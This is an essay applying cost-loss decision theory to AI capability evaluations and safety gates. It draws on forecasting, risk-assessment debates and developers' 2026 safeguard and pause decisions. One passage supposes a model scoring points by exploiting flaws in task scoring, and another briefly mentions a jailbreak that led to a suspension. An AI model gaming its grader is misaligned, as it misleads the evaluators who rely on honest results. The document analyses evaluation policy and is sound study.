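A developer at a safety gate has to choose between two actions, and meteorologists have long studied decisions of this form. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider a governor who has to decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. Evacuation costs *C*. If the hurricane strikes an unprepared city, the loss is *L*. With a probability *p* of a strike, waiting has an expected loss of *pL*, so the governor should evacuate when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

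*p* > *C* / *L*

If an evacuation costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent when a hurricane hits, a governor should order it whenever the probability of a hit is above 10%, even if a miss is more likely.

For a developer, *C* is the cost of safeguards and *L* is the loss they avert if the model is above the capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is 24 hours, which is three times the evaluator's median, or 1.55 standard deviations above it on the logarithmic scale. The probability that the model is above the threshold is then about 6%, so the developer should add safeguards only if they cost less than about 1/17 of the loss. Safeguards that cost a fiftieth of the loss are worth adding, but those that cost a tenth are not. If the cheaper safeguards would avert only a quarter of the loss, *C*/*L* rises from 2% to 8% and they are no longer worth their cost. The developer would then need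 to look for better ones or consider withholding the model.

The developer can reach the same decision by comparing a percentile with the 24-hour threshold. The chance of being above 24 hours exceeds 2% exactly when the 98th percentile is above 24 hours, and the 98th percentile of the evaluator's belief is about 34 hours. If *C*/*L* were 1 in 10, the developer would use the 90th percentile, which is 19.8 hours and below the threshold. In general, the developer should use the 1 − *C*/*L* percentile.

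Wrongly passing a dangerous model costs a developer *L* − *C*, because it loses *L* when it could have spent *C* on safeguards. Wrongly restricting a harmless model costs *C*. With these costs, the *a*/(*a* + *b*) rule gives (*L* − *C*)/*L*, or 1 − *C*/*L*. A developer that compares its median with the threshold therefore acts as if safeguards cost half as much as the disaster they prevent.

Palmer and Richardson compared a single high-resolution forecast of heavy rain over Europe in the summer of 2014 with an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread gives a probability. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio of cost to loss. For users with very low or very high ratios, the single forecast was worse than knowing only how often heavy rain usually falls. Dangerous capabilities are likely to involve low ratios, so a developer that receives only a best guess is in much the same position.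 Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, likewise holds that forecasters generally need to supply the whole distribution, because the mean is the best forecast only in a very limited set of situations.

The rule minimises the average loss, but some decision-makers care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, modelled a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, with protection costing a tenth of the loss. The best false alarm rate was 8% of uneventful days for minimising the expected total loss, and 23% for minimising a high percentile of it. A government that gives a catastrophe more weight than its average loss should therefore act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*. Alternatively, it could raise *L* to reflect that extra weight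 and keep the same rule.

False alarms can reduce trust, which calls for an adjustment in the other direction. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, note that the usual rule prescribes what users should do and assumes that they obey every warning. They add a compliance rate, the probability that someone who receives a warning acts on it. If that rate falls as false alarms accumulate, the evaluator should wait for a somewhat higher probability before giving a warning. This correction is unnecessary when a developer has bound itself to act on every warning.

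### When the tail is guesswork

The 98th percentile is only as reliable as the evaluator's knowledge of the top 2% of her belief, and test results provide little evidence about that region. Suppose a colleague agrees with her that the median is 8 hours and that the 95% interval runs from 2 to 32, but uses a curve with heavier tails, Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom on the logarithmic scale. This is a standard choice when large errors are more common than under a bell curve. At costs of 9 to 1, his best estimate is about 16 hours and hers is about 20. At 99 to 1, his is about 58 and hers is about 41. At 999 to 1, his is about 685 and hers is about 71. The mean of his belief is infinite, so he can't use squared error in hours to choose an estimate.

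They could not practically run enough tests to find out which curve is right. They would disagree much less at the 24-hour gate, because he puts the chance of exceeding it at about 4% and she puts it at 6%. Both would add safeguards at a cost ratio of 1 in 50 but not at 1 in 10. Guesswork about the tail is most harmful when the cost ratio is extreme or the threshold is far above anything the testers have measured.

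METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the suite METR used in March had no task longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The part of Claude Opus 4.6's interval between 30 and 66 hours therefore came from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task. Better results on easy tasks can also lower the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, an improvement on its real performance, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

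Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. METR found that estimates based on reasonable choices generally stayed inside its published intervals, and it considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. This supports the intervals more than it supports any exact percentile within them. Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, also doesn't fit a lognormal distribution, which would have a median of nearly 19 hours, while METR's point estimate was 12.

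Leaving out a source of error can reverse a decision, even if that error is equally likely to push the estimate up or down. Suppose the evaluator allows for the systematic error in human times, which ErnestScribbler put at a factor of 2.3. She makes the generous assumption that it is an independent error with a standard deviation of that size. Her median stays at 8 hours, but the chance that the model is above 24 hours rises from 6% to about 16%, so she should now recommend safeguards at a cost ratio of 1 in 10.

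### When the costs are unknown, disputed or unlimited

The costs are even harder to measure. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in the loss and concede that their method requires someone to put a number on it. For an AI system that might help with an attack, *L* depends on who would use it, what they would attempt and how many people they would harm. *C* is uncertain too, because it includes the benefits that users lose when a developer delays or restricts a model.

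At a gate, though, the developer needs to know only whether the cost ratio is above or below break-even. Suppose the chance of exceeding the threshold is 6%, and one adviser thinks the loss is 50 times the cost of safeguards while another thinks it is 5,000 times. Both should recommend safeguards, even though they disagree by a factor of a hundred. They would need to resolve the disagreement only if one of them put the figure below 17. When a report has to give a number, that number is more sensitive to the costs, but the sensitivity is modest under the evaluator's lognormal belief. Raising the cost ratio from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of eleven, only doubles the estimate.

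Unlimited losses are a more serious problem. As *L* grows, *C*/*L* approaches zero and the developer should act on ever smaller probabilities. A lognormal belief assigns some probability to every horizon, however long, so with an infinite loss the developer should add safeguards whatever the tests show, which makes testing pointless. Someone who believes that withholding AI could also cause unlimited harm can't use the rule at all, because the ratio of two infinite losses is undefined.

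One response is to cap the loss. Stephenson assumes a finite upper limit when he analyses very rare events, which is reasonable for storms because a storm can destroy only what is in its path. A cap on the harm from AI could likewise be set by counting the people and property at risk, but people who give weight to future generations will want a much higher cap than those who do not. Much of the result would then depend on the cap, and presenting it as an output of the formula would hide the moral judgment made in choosing that cap.

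If costs are proportional to the error, every estimate implies a cost ratio, even when the evaluator doesn't state one. The evaluator's median implies 1 to 1. Her mean of 10.3 hours is at about the 64th percentile of her belief and implies a little under 2 to 1. The top of her 95% interval, 32 hours, implies 39 to 1. People often choose a 95% interval out of habit, and few would defend a ratio of 39 to 1.

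It is harder to infer how a forecaster weighs errors from their forecasts when their belief is private. Zellner discusses economic forecasters who mostly underestimated inflation and overestimated growth. They may have been irrational, the period may have been unusual, or they may have been adjusting their forecasts towards the error with the smaller loss. Under LINEX loss, he can estimate *k* from the average past error, but only by assuming that the adjustment was deliberate. The method also needs the true values, which eventually become known for inflation but seldom for a model's capability.

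If the ratio is stated, readers don't have to infer it. It may still be badly wrong, and a precise figure can look more scientific than it is, but critics can dispute it and recalculate the decision with their own. This is true whether the evaluator or the decision-maker chooses the ratio. Suppose a developer accepts the 6% estimate and releases the model without safeguards. If it is following the rule, it must think the loss would be less than 17 times the cost of the safeguards, and the people who would bear that loss can ask why it thinks so.

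## Whether the evaluator or the decision-maker should add the caution

An evaluator can report what she believes about a model's capability and leave the cost ratio to the decision-maker, or she can choose a ratio herself and publish the percentile it implies. The argument for leaving the ratio to the decision-maker is that many people use the same measurement and bear different costs when it is wrong.

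### One measurement, many users

If an evaluator's median estimate is 8 hours and her 95% interval runs from 2 to 32, a forecaster for whom errors in both directions are equally costly needs her median. A company for which underestimating is nine times as costly as overestimating needs her 90th percentile, 19.8 hours. If she publishes the whole distribution, both can find the figure they need. If she publishes only 19.8 hours, the forecaster can't work back to 8, because a more confident evaluator with a median of 14 hours and an interval from about 8 to 24 would have published the same number.

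The company could also go wrong if its staff mistake the 19.8 hours for a median and multiply it by their usual factor of about 2.5. They would get 49 hours, which is above the 99th percentile of the evaluator's belief. They would then be acting as if underestimates were about 190 times as bad as overestimates, when the company considers them 9 times as bad.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the same case about vaccines in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He imagines tests that make it probable, but not certain, that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician who wants to inoculate children needs more assurance than a veterinarian who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will probably give one of them the wrong answer, and applying the physician's standard to everybody would be too strict for the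 veterinarian. Jeffrey's solution is to give both of them the probability and let them decide.

The argument is weaker when an evaluation has a single user. A developer that commissions a test for one release decision can tell the evaluator its cost ratio, and the evaluator can report the matching percentile without misleading the developer. But results often reach other users. When METR publishes a summary of a pre-release evaluation, for example, forecasters can use it too.

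Separation also requires the evaluator to give probabilities along with a range. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser warned that policy makers who receive a wide range without probabilities have to guess which end is likelier, a scientific question they are poorly placed to answer. They wanted scientists to say how likely each estimate was to be correct. They also favored separation for a political reason, which is that it makes it harder for officials to bend an estimate towards the policy they prefer and means that officials don't have to accept a scientist's value judgments as findings.

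### Inductive risk

Some philosophers deny that scientists can leave it to other people to weigh the consequences of error. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

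Jeffrey's answer is that scientists should report probabilities without accepting any hypotheses. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 6% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 6%, and had to decide that her evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws and don't attach a probability to them.

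*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the argument to choices that scientists make before they accept or reject a hypothesis. Its main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists have examined the same slides of female rat livers at least three times, in 1978 for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who calls every borderline growth a cancer will tend to make it look more dangerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem,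 because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver. Regulators who see only the totals can't adjust these judgments to reflect how bad they think each kind of error would be.

People who evaluate AI make similar judgments. Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times and clearly succeeds 4 times. In 3 other runs it gets the points, but reviewers can't agree on whether it did the task as intended or exploited a flaw in the scoring. Its success rate is 20%, or 35% if the disputed runs count as successes. A reader who sees only one figure won't know that someone had to choose how to count those runs.

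She could publish both, which is roughly what Betz (2013) recommends in *In defence of the value free ideal*. Scientists can give ranges, repeat an analysis under different assumptions, or say what follows if the reader accepts a certain assumption. They can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, when nobody needs to weigh the consequences of its being wrong. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidance for authors, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge. Authors should state a full probability distribution for a quantity if they have one, and only its order of magnitude if that is all they know. Betz therefore asks for less than Jeffrey, who wanted a probability every time.

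Douglas had already answered this kind of proposal in a 2009 book, where she wrote that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that a scientist who treats the remaining error as unimportant has made a moral judgment. Betz thinks this is true of some hedged claims but not all, and he seems right about the example above. "Between 20% and 35%, depending on three disputed runs" leaves little error to worry about as a description of what happened in the test.

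A developer wants to know about runs that haven't happened yet. An evaluator could say with near certainty that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of more than one minute, but nobody could use that to decide on safeguards. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that the demand for informative claims always conflicts with the demand for reliable ones, and that no formal method settles the trade-off. Even an analyst who runs several statistical models has to decide which ones and how many. Against Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC still has to translate its claims for its readers. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also concludes that advisers can't avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

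Another question is whose values these should be. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment and asks what authority scientists have to weigh social consequences for everyone else. Hicks and colleagues answer that scientists needn't use their own values and could instead use those of elected officials or follow an agency's legal duty to protect health.

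Rudner and Douglas are probably right that an evaluator can't remove every value judgment from her work, but that doesn't mean she should also multiply her estimate by 2.5. Her unavoidable choices may matter much less than the cost ratio. In METR's data, fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, while the 99th percentile of the imaginary evaluator's belief is five times her median. Rudner also wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make, and an evaluator who adds caution without saying so isn't being precise.

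### How caution compounds

Small amounts of caution at several stages can add up to more than anyone intended. Suppose a company estimates the yearly harm from misuse of a model by multiplying the number of attackers, the successful attacks per attacker and the damage per attack. A different team estimates each quantity and reports its 95th percentile to be safe.

Assume that the three quantities are independent and lognormal, with the same standard deviation σ on the logarithmic scale. Each team's figure is then 1.645σ above its median on that scale. Multiplying the figures adds their logarithms, so the product is 3 × 1.645σ above its own median. But independent errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ. The product is therefore

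3 × 1.645 / √3 ≈ 2.85

standard deviations above its median, which is about the 99.8th percentile. Each team chose a figure that suits costs of 19 to 1, and together they produced one that suits costs of about 450 to 1.

If each team is as uncertain as the evaluator with the 8-hour median, its 95th percentile is 3.2 times its median, and multiplying the teams' 95th percentiles gives 33 times the median harm. The actual 95th percentile of the harm is only 7.5 times the median. To produce that figure, each team would have to report roughly its 83rd percentile, which would be hard to guess without doing the calculation.

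In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) gives the general result for risks that are products of independent factors and notes that the effect depends on the number of factors. With five factors instead of three, the chance that the true harm exceeds the estimate falls to about 1 in 8,500. Two risks can therefore receive very different amounts of caution because one calculation has more factors. If the three quantities were not independent but always rose and fell together, low values of one would never offset high values of another, and the product would stay at the 95th percentile.

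The standard remedy is to carry whole distributions through the calculation and choose a percentile once, at the end. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) reports that worry about conservative point estimates had led researchers to do this by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and calculates the result. This approach is impossible if the teams hand over only their cautious figures.

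### The dispute over environmental risks

American regulators have argued for decades about who should add the caution. When Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote, EPA staff assessing a suspected carcinogen typically chose the more alarming assumption at each step. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. They used results from the most sensitive strain of animal and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones. They converted mouse doses to human doses by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about thirteenfold. The agency's leaders usually saw only the final "plausible upper bound".

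Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that each assumption could look prudent even when the combination was not believable. If a risk is the product of five factors and assessors double each one, the result is 32 times too high. They cited an analysis of a dry-cleaning fluid in which experts considered just two values for each of three factors, and the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

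Exaggeration would do less damage if it were uniform, because officials could still rank the risks correctly. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overestimate A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and officials who restrict B first will leave people exposed to the greater danger. Uncertainty makes this worse. A chemical with a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 is twice as dangerous as one with a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a 95% chance of being harmless, but comparing their upper bounds makes the second look ten times as dangerous as the first.

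Nichols and Zeckhauser's real case is the EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol. Critics feared that it would increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers who had breathed far higher concentrations than the public does. The lead estimate included only effects documented near current exposure levels, and for heart disease it covered only white men aged 40 to 59. Even so, the EPA attributed fewer than four cancers a year to benzene from service stations and thought the lead rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene too. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the case ended well, so it shows how lopsided the estimates were without showing that they led to a bad decision.

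The case for cautious assumptions starts from scientific uncertainty. In the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, one member of an expert committee, writing on behalf of like-minded colleagues, asks the EPA to give equal weight to whether a default assumption is scientifically plausible and whether it tends to protect public health where the science is uncertain. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted officials to use the expected value of a risk, which requires a probability for each competing theory of how small doses cause cancer. But they admit that neither theory nor experiment can show which one is most accurate. An assessor who has to invent those probabilities may be no more objective than one who follows a published rule, and other people can at least see and dispute the rule.

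Correcting the numbers might also change fewer minds than the critics hope. The Resources magazine article *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* discusses Alar, a chemical growers used on apples. If a cautious estimate is 5,300 extra deaths and a realistic one is 530, the public might find both unacceptable. According to the article, a better argument against conservatism is that it distorts comparisons between different risks in hidden ways, which officials can't correct for just by giving less weight to cancer.

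That point does seem decisive when someone has to rank risks. A company with a fixed safety budget would have the EPA's problem if its cybersecurity team reported medians while its biology team reported 95th percentiles. When there is one decision and nothing to compare, a cautious default does less harm, provided that someone checks whether the final figure is plausible, as well as each assumption. The Mercatus Center (2012), a market-oriented research centre, was still objecting that risk assessments included policy choices.

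### Learning first, weighting afterwards

Machine learning offers a direct test of whether to add the caution early or late. Engineers often train pneumonia detectors with a loss function that penalizes missed cases much more than false alarms. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training on a neutral loss and adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

They used two standard tasks, diagnosing chest X-rays and recognising objects in small photographs from the CIFAR collection. In each experiment they gave one category, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other. The late adjustment multiplies the probability of the important category by 99 and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With two categories, a neutral probability of 1% becomes 50%, and 10% becomes 92%. They trained each version five times and scored both on new images with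 the same weighted loss, which should have favoured the systems trained on it.

| Category with 99 times the weight | Average loss, lopsided training | Average loss, neutral training then adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
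| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Neutral training followed by adjustment did better than lopsided training in every comparison, and in all but infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of lopsided training. The gains were smaller when Autor and colleagues scored the final labels instead of the probabilities. The weighted score for correct labels rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and by less than 1% for cats and maple trees, and did not change for an enlarged heart or infiltration.

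Autor and colleagues explain that a classifier has to learn what the images show as well as choose what to report, and the lopsided loss interferes with the learning. Suppose the system could learn enough about an X-ray to raise its neutral probability of pneumonia from 30% to 60%. Under the 99-to-1 weighting, its best report would rise only from 97.7% to 99.3%. The loss would barely change, so training would do little to teach the system the difference. They add that the lopsided loss rewards learning more strongly at extreme probabilities, so it might work well on tasks where the early learning is very easy.

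The classifier experiments give a reason to suspect that early caution can make human evaluators learn less, but they aren't evidence that it does. A team whose only instruction is never to underestimate a model could run a few tests, publish a very high number and stop, which a team that has to produce an accurate distribution can't do. But people may respond to penalties differently from classifiers. Making every penalty larger doesn't help a classifier learn, because engineers would offset the change by making it learn in smaller steps. An evaluator who dreads missing a dangerous ability might work harder, trying more prompts and better tools. The classifiers also had thousands of images with known labels to learn from, while evaluators seldom find out a model's true capability.

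Neutral training with no adjustment afterwards did worse than lopsided training, so an unbiased estimate is a better starting point only if someone then adds the caution.

### When decision-makers can't or won't add it

The decision-maker may not be able to add the caution properly. Few executives or officials have practice in reading a percentile off a distribution, and Betz mentions other philosophers' worry that policy makers will ignore advice with too many qualifications. He notes that they offer little evidence for this, but he takes it seriously.

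A decision-maker's incentives are a harder problem than its skill. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about holding back a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. An AI developer probably errs in the opposite direction, because it earns money from a release while outsiders bear most of the harm. Given the same unbiased distribution, the regulator would probably add too much caution and the developer too little.

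An evaluator who expects this might pad her estimate to protect the public. This could work for a while, but Nichols and Zeckhauser expected officials to start discounting estimates once they learned the estimates were inflated, and some would discount more than others. If a developer suspects that an 8-hour estimate was padded by a factor of 2.5, it will divide by 2.5 and plan for a model with a horizon of 3.2 hours, even if 8 hours was an honest median. So one evaluator's padding can make developers underestimate models that other evaluators have measured honestly.

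Someone could instead fix the cost ratio before the tests begin. The evaluator would then publish her distribution and the percentile that the ratio requires, and the developer could use them without any statistical skill. But if the developer picks the ratio, its incentives are as bad as before. A regulator or some other outsider would have to set a ratio that counts the harm to everyone else.

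## When a safety gate should use an upper-bound estimate

A developer at a safety gate has one decision to make, and the people who would suffer from a mistaken release usually have no say in it. This makes the gate the most natural place for an upper-bound estimate, such as the 95th percentile of what the evidence allows. The argument for using one has four premises:

1. Missing a dangerous capability costs more than a false alarm.
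2. Tests miss capabilities more often than they invent them.
3. A model can gain capability after testing, through better tools or further training.
4. Developers can relax safeguards later if they turn out to be unnecessary.

The only reason to overestimate a model's capability on purpose is that underestimating it would do more harm. If tests tend to underestimate capability and models tend to improve after testing, even an unbiased estimate of what attackers will be able to do with a model has to be higher than the test result, because ignoring these tendencies would bias it downwards. Being able to relax safeguards matters because it makes false alarms less harmful.

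### What false alarms cost

A miss must be much worse than a false alarm to justify an upper bound as high as the 95th percentile. The evaluator in the earlier example, whose median estimate of a model's time horizon is 8 hours, should report her 67th percentile, 10.8 hours, if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. She should report her 95th percentile, 25.6 hours, only if a miss is 19 times as bad. With a 24-hour threshold, the model would pass the gate at 10.8 hours and fail at 25.6.

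Anthropic had to weigh these costs in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange for requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When a classifier flagged one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It expected many false positives, but thought that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic".

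The rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic, and an answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal. But a lawyer might never notice the safeguards, while a biologist would run into them all day. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered them and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Safeguards can also interfere with unrelated work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards affect performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable lost 5.1 points to its cyber safeguards on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

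The larger loss is probably in medicine. Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and found strong candidates for nine of their 14 protein targets. In August, Anthropic still considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Delaying treatments can also cause deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a dangerous model would lead to 20,000 deaths. If the safeguards delay treatments that would have saved 1,000 people, the developer should add them when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If the delay leads to 4,000 deaths, the threshold rises to 20%. The evaluator puts the chance that her model is above 24 hours at 6%, which would justify the safeguards if the delay led to 1,000 deaths but not if it led to 4,000.

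In cyber defence, a false alarm can lead to the same kind of harm as a miss. If safeguards stop a defender from finding a flaw in her own software, an attacker may find it first. Developers can reduce this harm by exempting vetted users from the safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to its successor. Vetting is less helpful to volunteers who maintain free software.

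Broad safeguards can also make some benefits available sooner. Anthropic's alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers, which would have kept the model from programmers as well as biologists. A high cost ratio seems reasonable for biological weapons, because the harm could be enormous and a developer can confine the restrictions to a few fields. It is harder to justify for cybersecurity, at least when defenders can't easily get an exemption.

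### Tests that miss abilities and tests that invent them

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't draw out its full abilities. When Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations in 2024, it found that some lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the test results for an agent that browses the web and operates a computer as a lower bound, because further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out abilities the testers never saw. Grading errors can also hide ability. The agent scored below an older model on a set of factual questions, and OpenAI's staff found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading.

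The agent could also score too high by looking up answers online, which OpenAI calls contamination. A high score on tidy tasks may also exaggerate what a novice could achieve in a laboratory with the model's help. A model may answer every written question about growing a virus, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the processes behind biological weapons as skill-intensive and prone to failure, often with steps where people get stuck.

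Poor elicitation makes testers underestimate how well a model can do a task, while tasks that are tidier than real conditions make them overestimate what success means for a real attack. Which error is larger depends on the test. Tests are most likely to underestimate capability on long, open-ended work, where scaffolds and extra attempts make the most difference, and least likely to do so on written questions with published answers.

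Evaluators should correct known inflation in a score before adding caution. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator finds in the records that it looked up the answers to 15 of those 60. She could drop the 15 tasks, which leaves 45 passes out of 85, or 53%, and then use a high percentile of the uncertainty around that estimate as the upper bound. If she keeps the 60% to be safe, the amount of caution she adds depends on how many answers happened to be online rather than on how harmful each kind of error would be.

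### Capability gained after release

Suppose better tools double the horizon of the evaluator's 8-hour model within a year. The chance that its horizon is above 24 hours would rise from 6% today to about 28%. If safeguards cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent, they are not worth adding at 6% but are well worth adding at 28%.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers doesn't need to act on the 28% yet if it can test the model again in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in 2024 the company lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of testing well. At the rate in the example, the chance reaches about 14% after six months, which is above the 10% at which safeguards become worthwhile. The estimate therefore needs to include only the gains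 that the developer expects before it can next test and act.

A developer can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after publishing them. Anyone can copy them, retrain the model to stop refusing requests and connect it to better tools. The developer's estimate has to cover whatever people may do with the model for as long as it remains useful, so in the example the developer should act on at least the 28% before publishing. That would probably mean withholding the weights, since safeguards on the company's servers don't apply to private copies.

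A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still suspend access or add safeguards after release. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after its launch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, had prompted the US government to impose export controls. By 1 July the model was available again with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither the suspension nor the classifier would have affected the copies people already had.

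Some mistakes can't be reversed even if a developer hosts a model instead of publishing its weights, because an attacker keeps whatever he has learned. Withholding the weights would also prevent little harm if people can already download an equally capable model. Publishing them lets outsiders study the model and build on it, and a developer should take the loss of those benefits into account when deciding whether to withhold them.

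### Caution in company frameworks and the EU Code

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, kept a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in the scale of training. A year later the company conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It replaced the number with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, which moved the burden of proof to whoever thought the model was safe.

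Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, also puts the burden of proof on developers. When AI systems can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers can support that argument with evidence about their safeguards, so they don't have to prove that the model can't give this help.

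This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Safeguards also prevent less harm when a rival's model could do the same damage. This may be true, but every company in a race can make the same argument.

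For automated AI research, the policy builds caution into the quantity being estimated by including future models. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, where automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026 because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

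An earlier disagreement shows that the choice of estimate can decide whether a gate closes. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the unpublished figures in Anthropic's August risk report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A gate that used the central figure would have stayed open, because 1.97 is less than 2, but almost any upper-bound estimate would have closed it, at least on the size of the acceleration. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Its chief executive still opposes a halt to development, calling it infeasible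 and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but wants the industry to slow down.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels that include "High" and "Critical". In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. In practice, the company also puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, then an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal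 work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's agents for risky actions, including during training.

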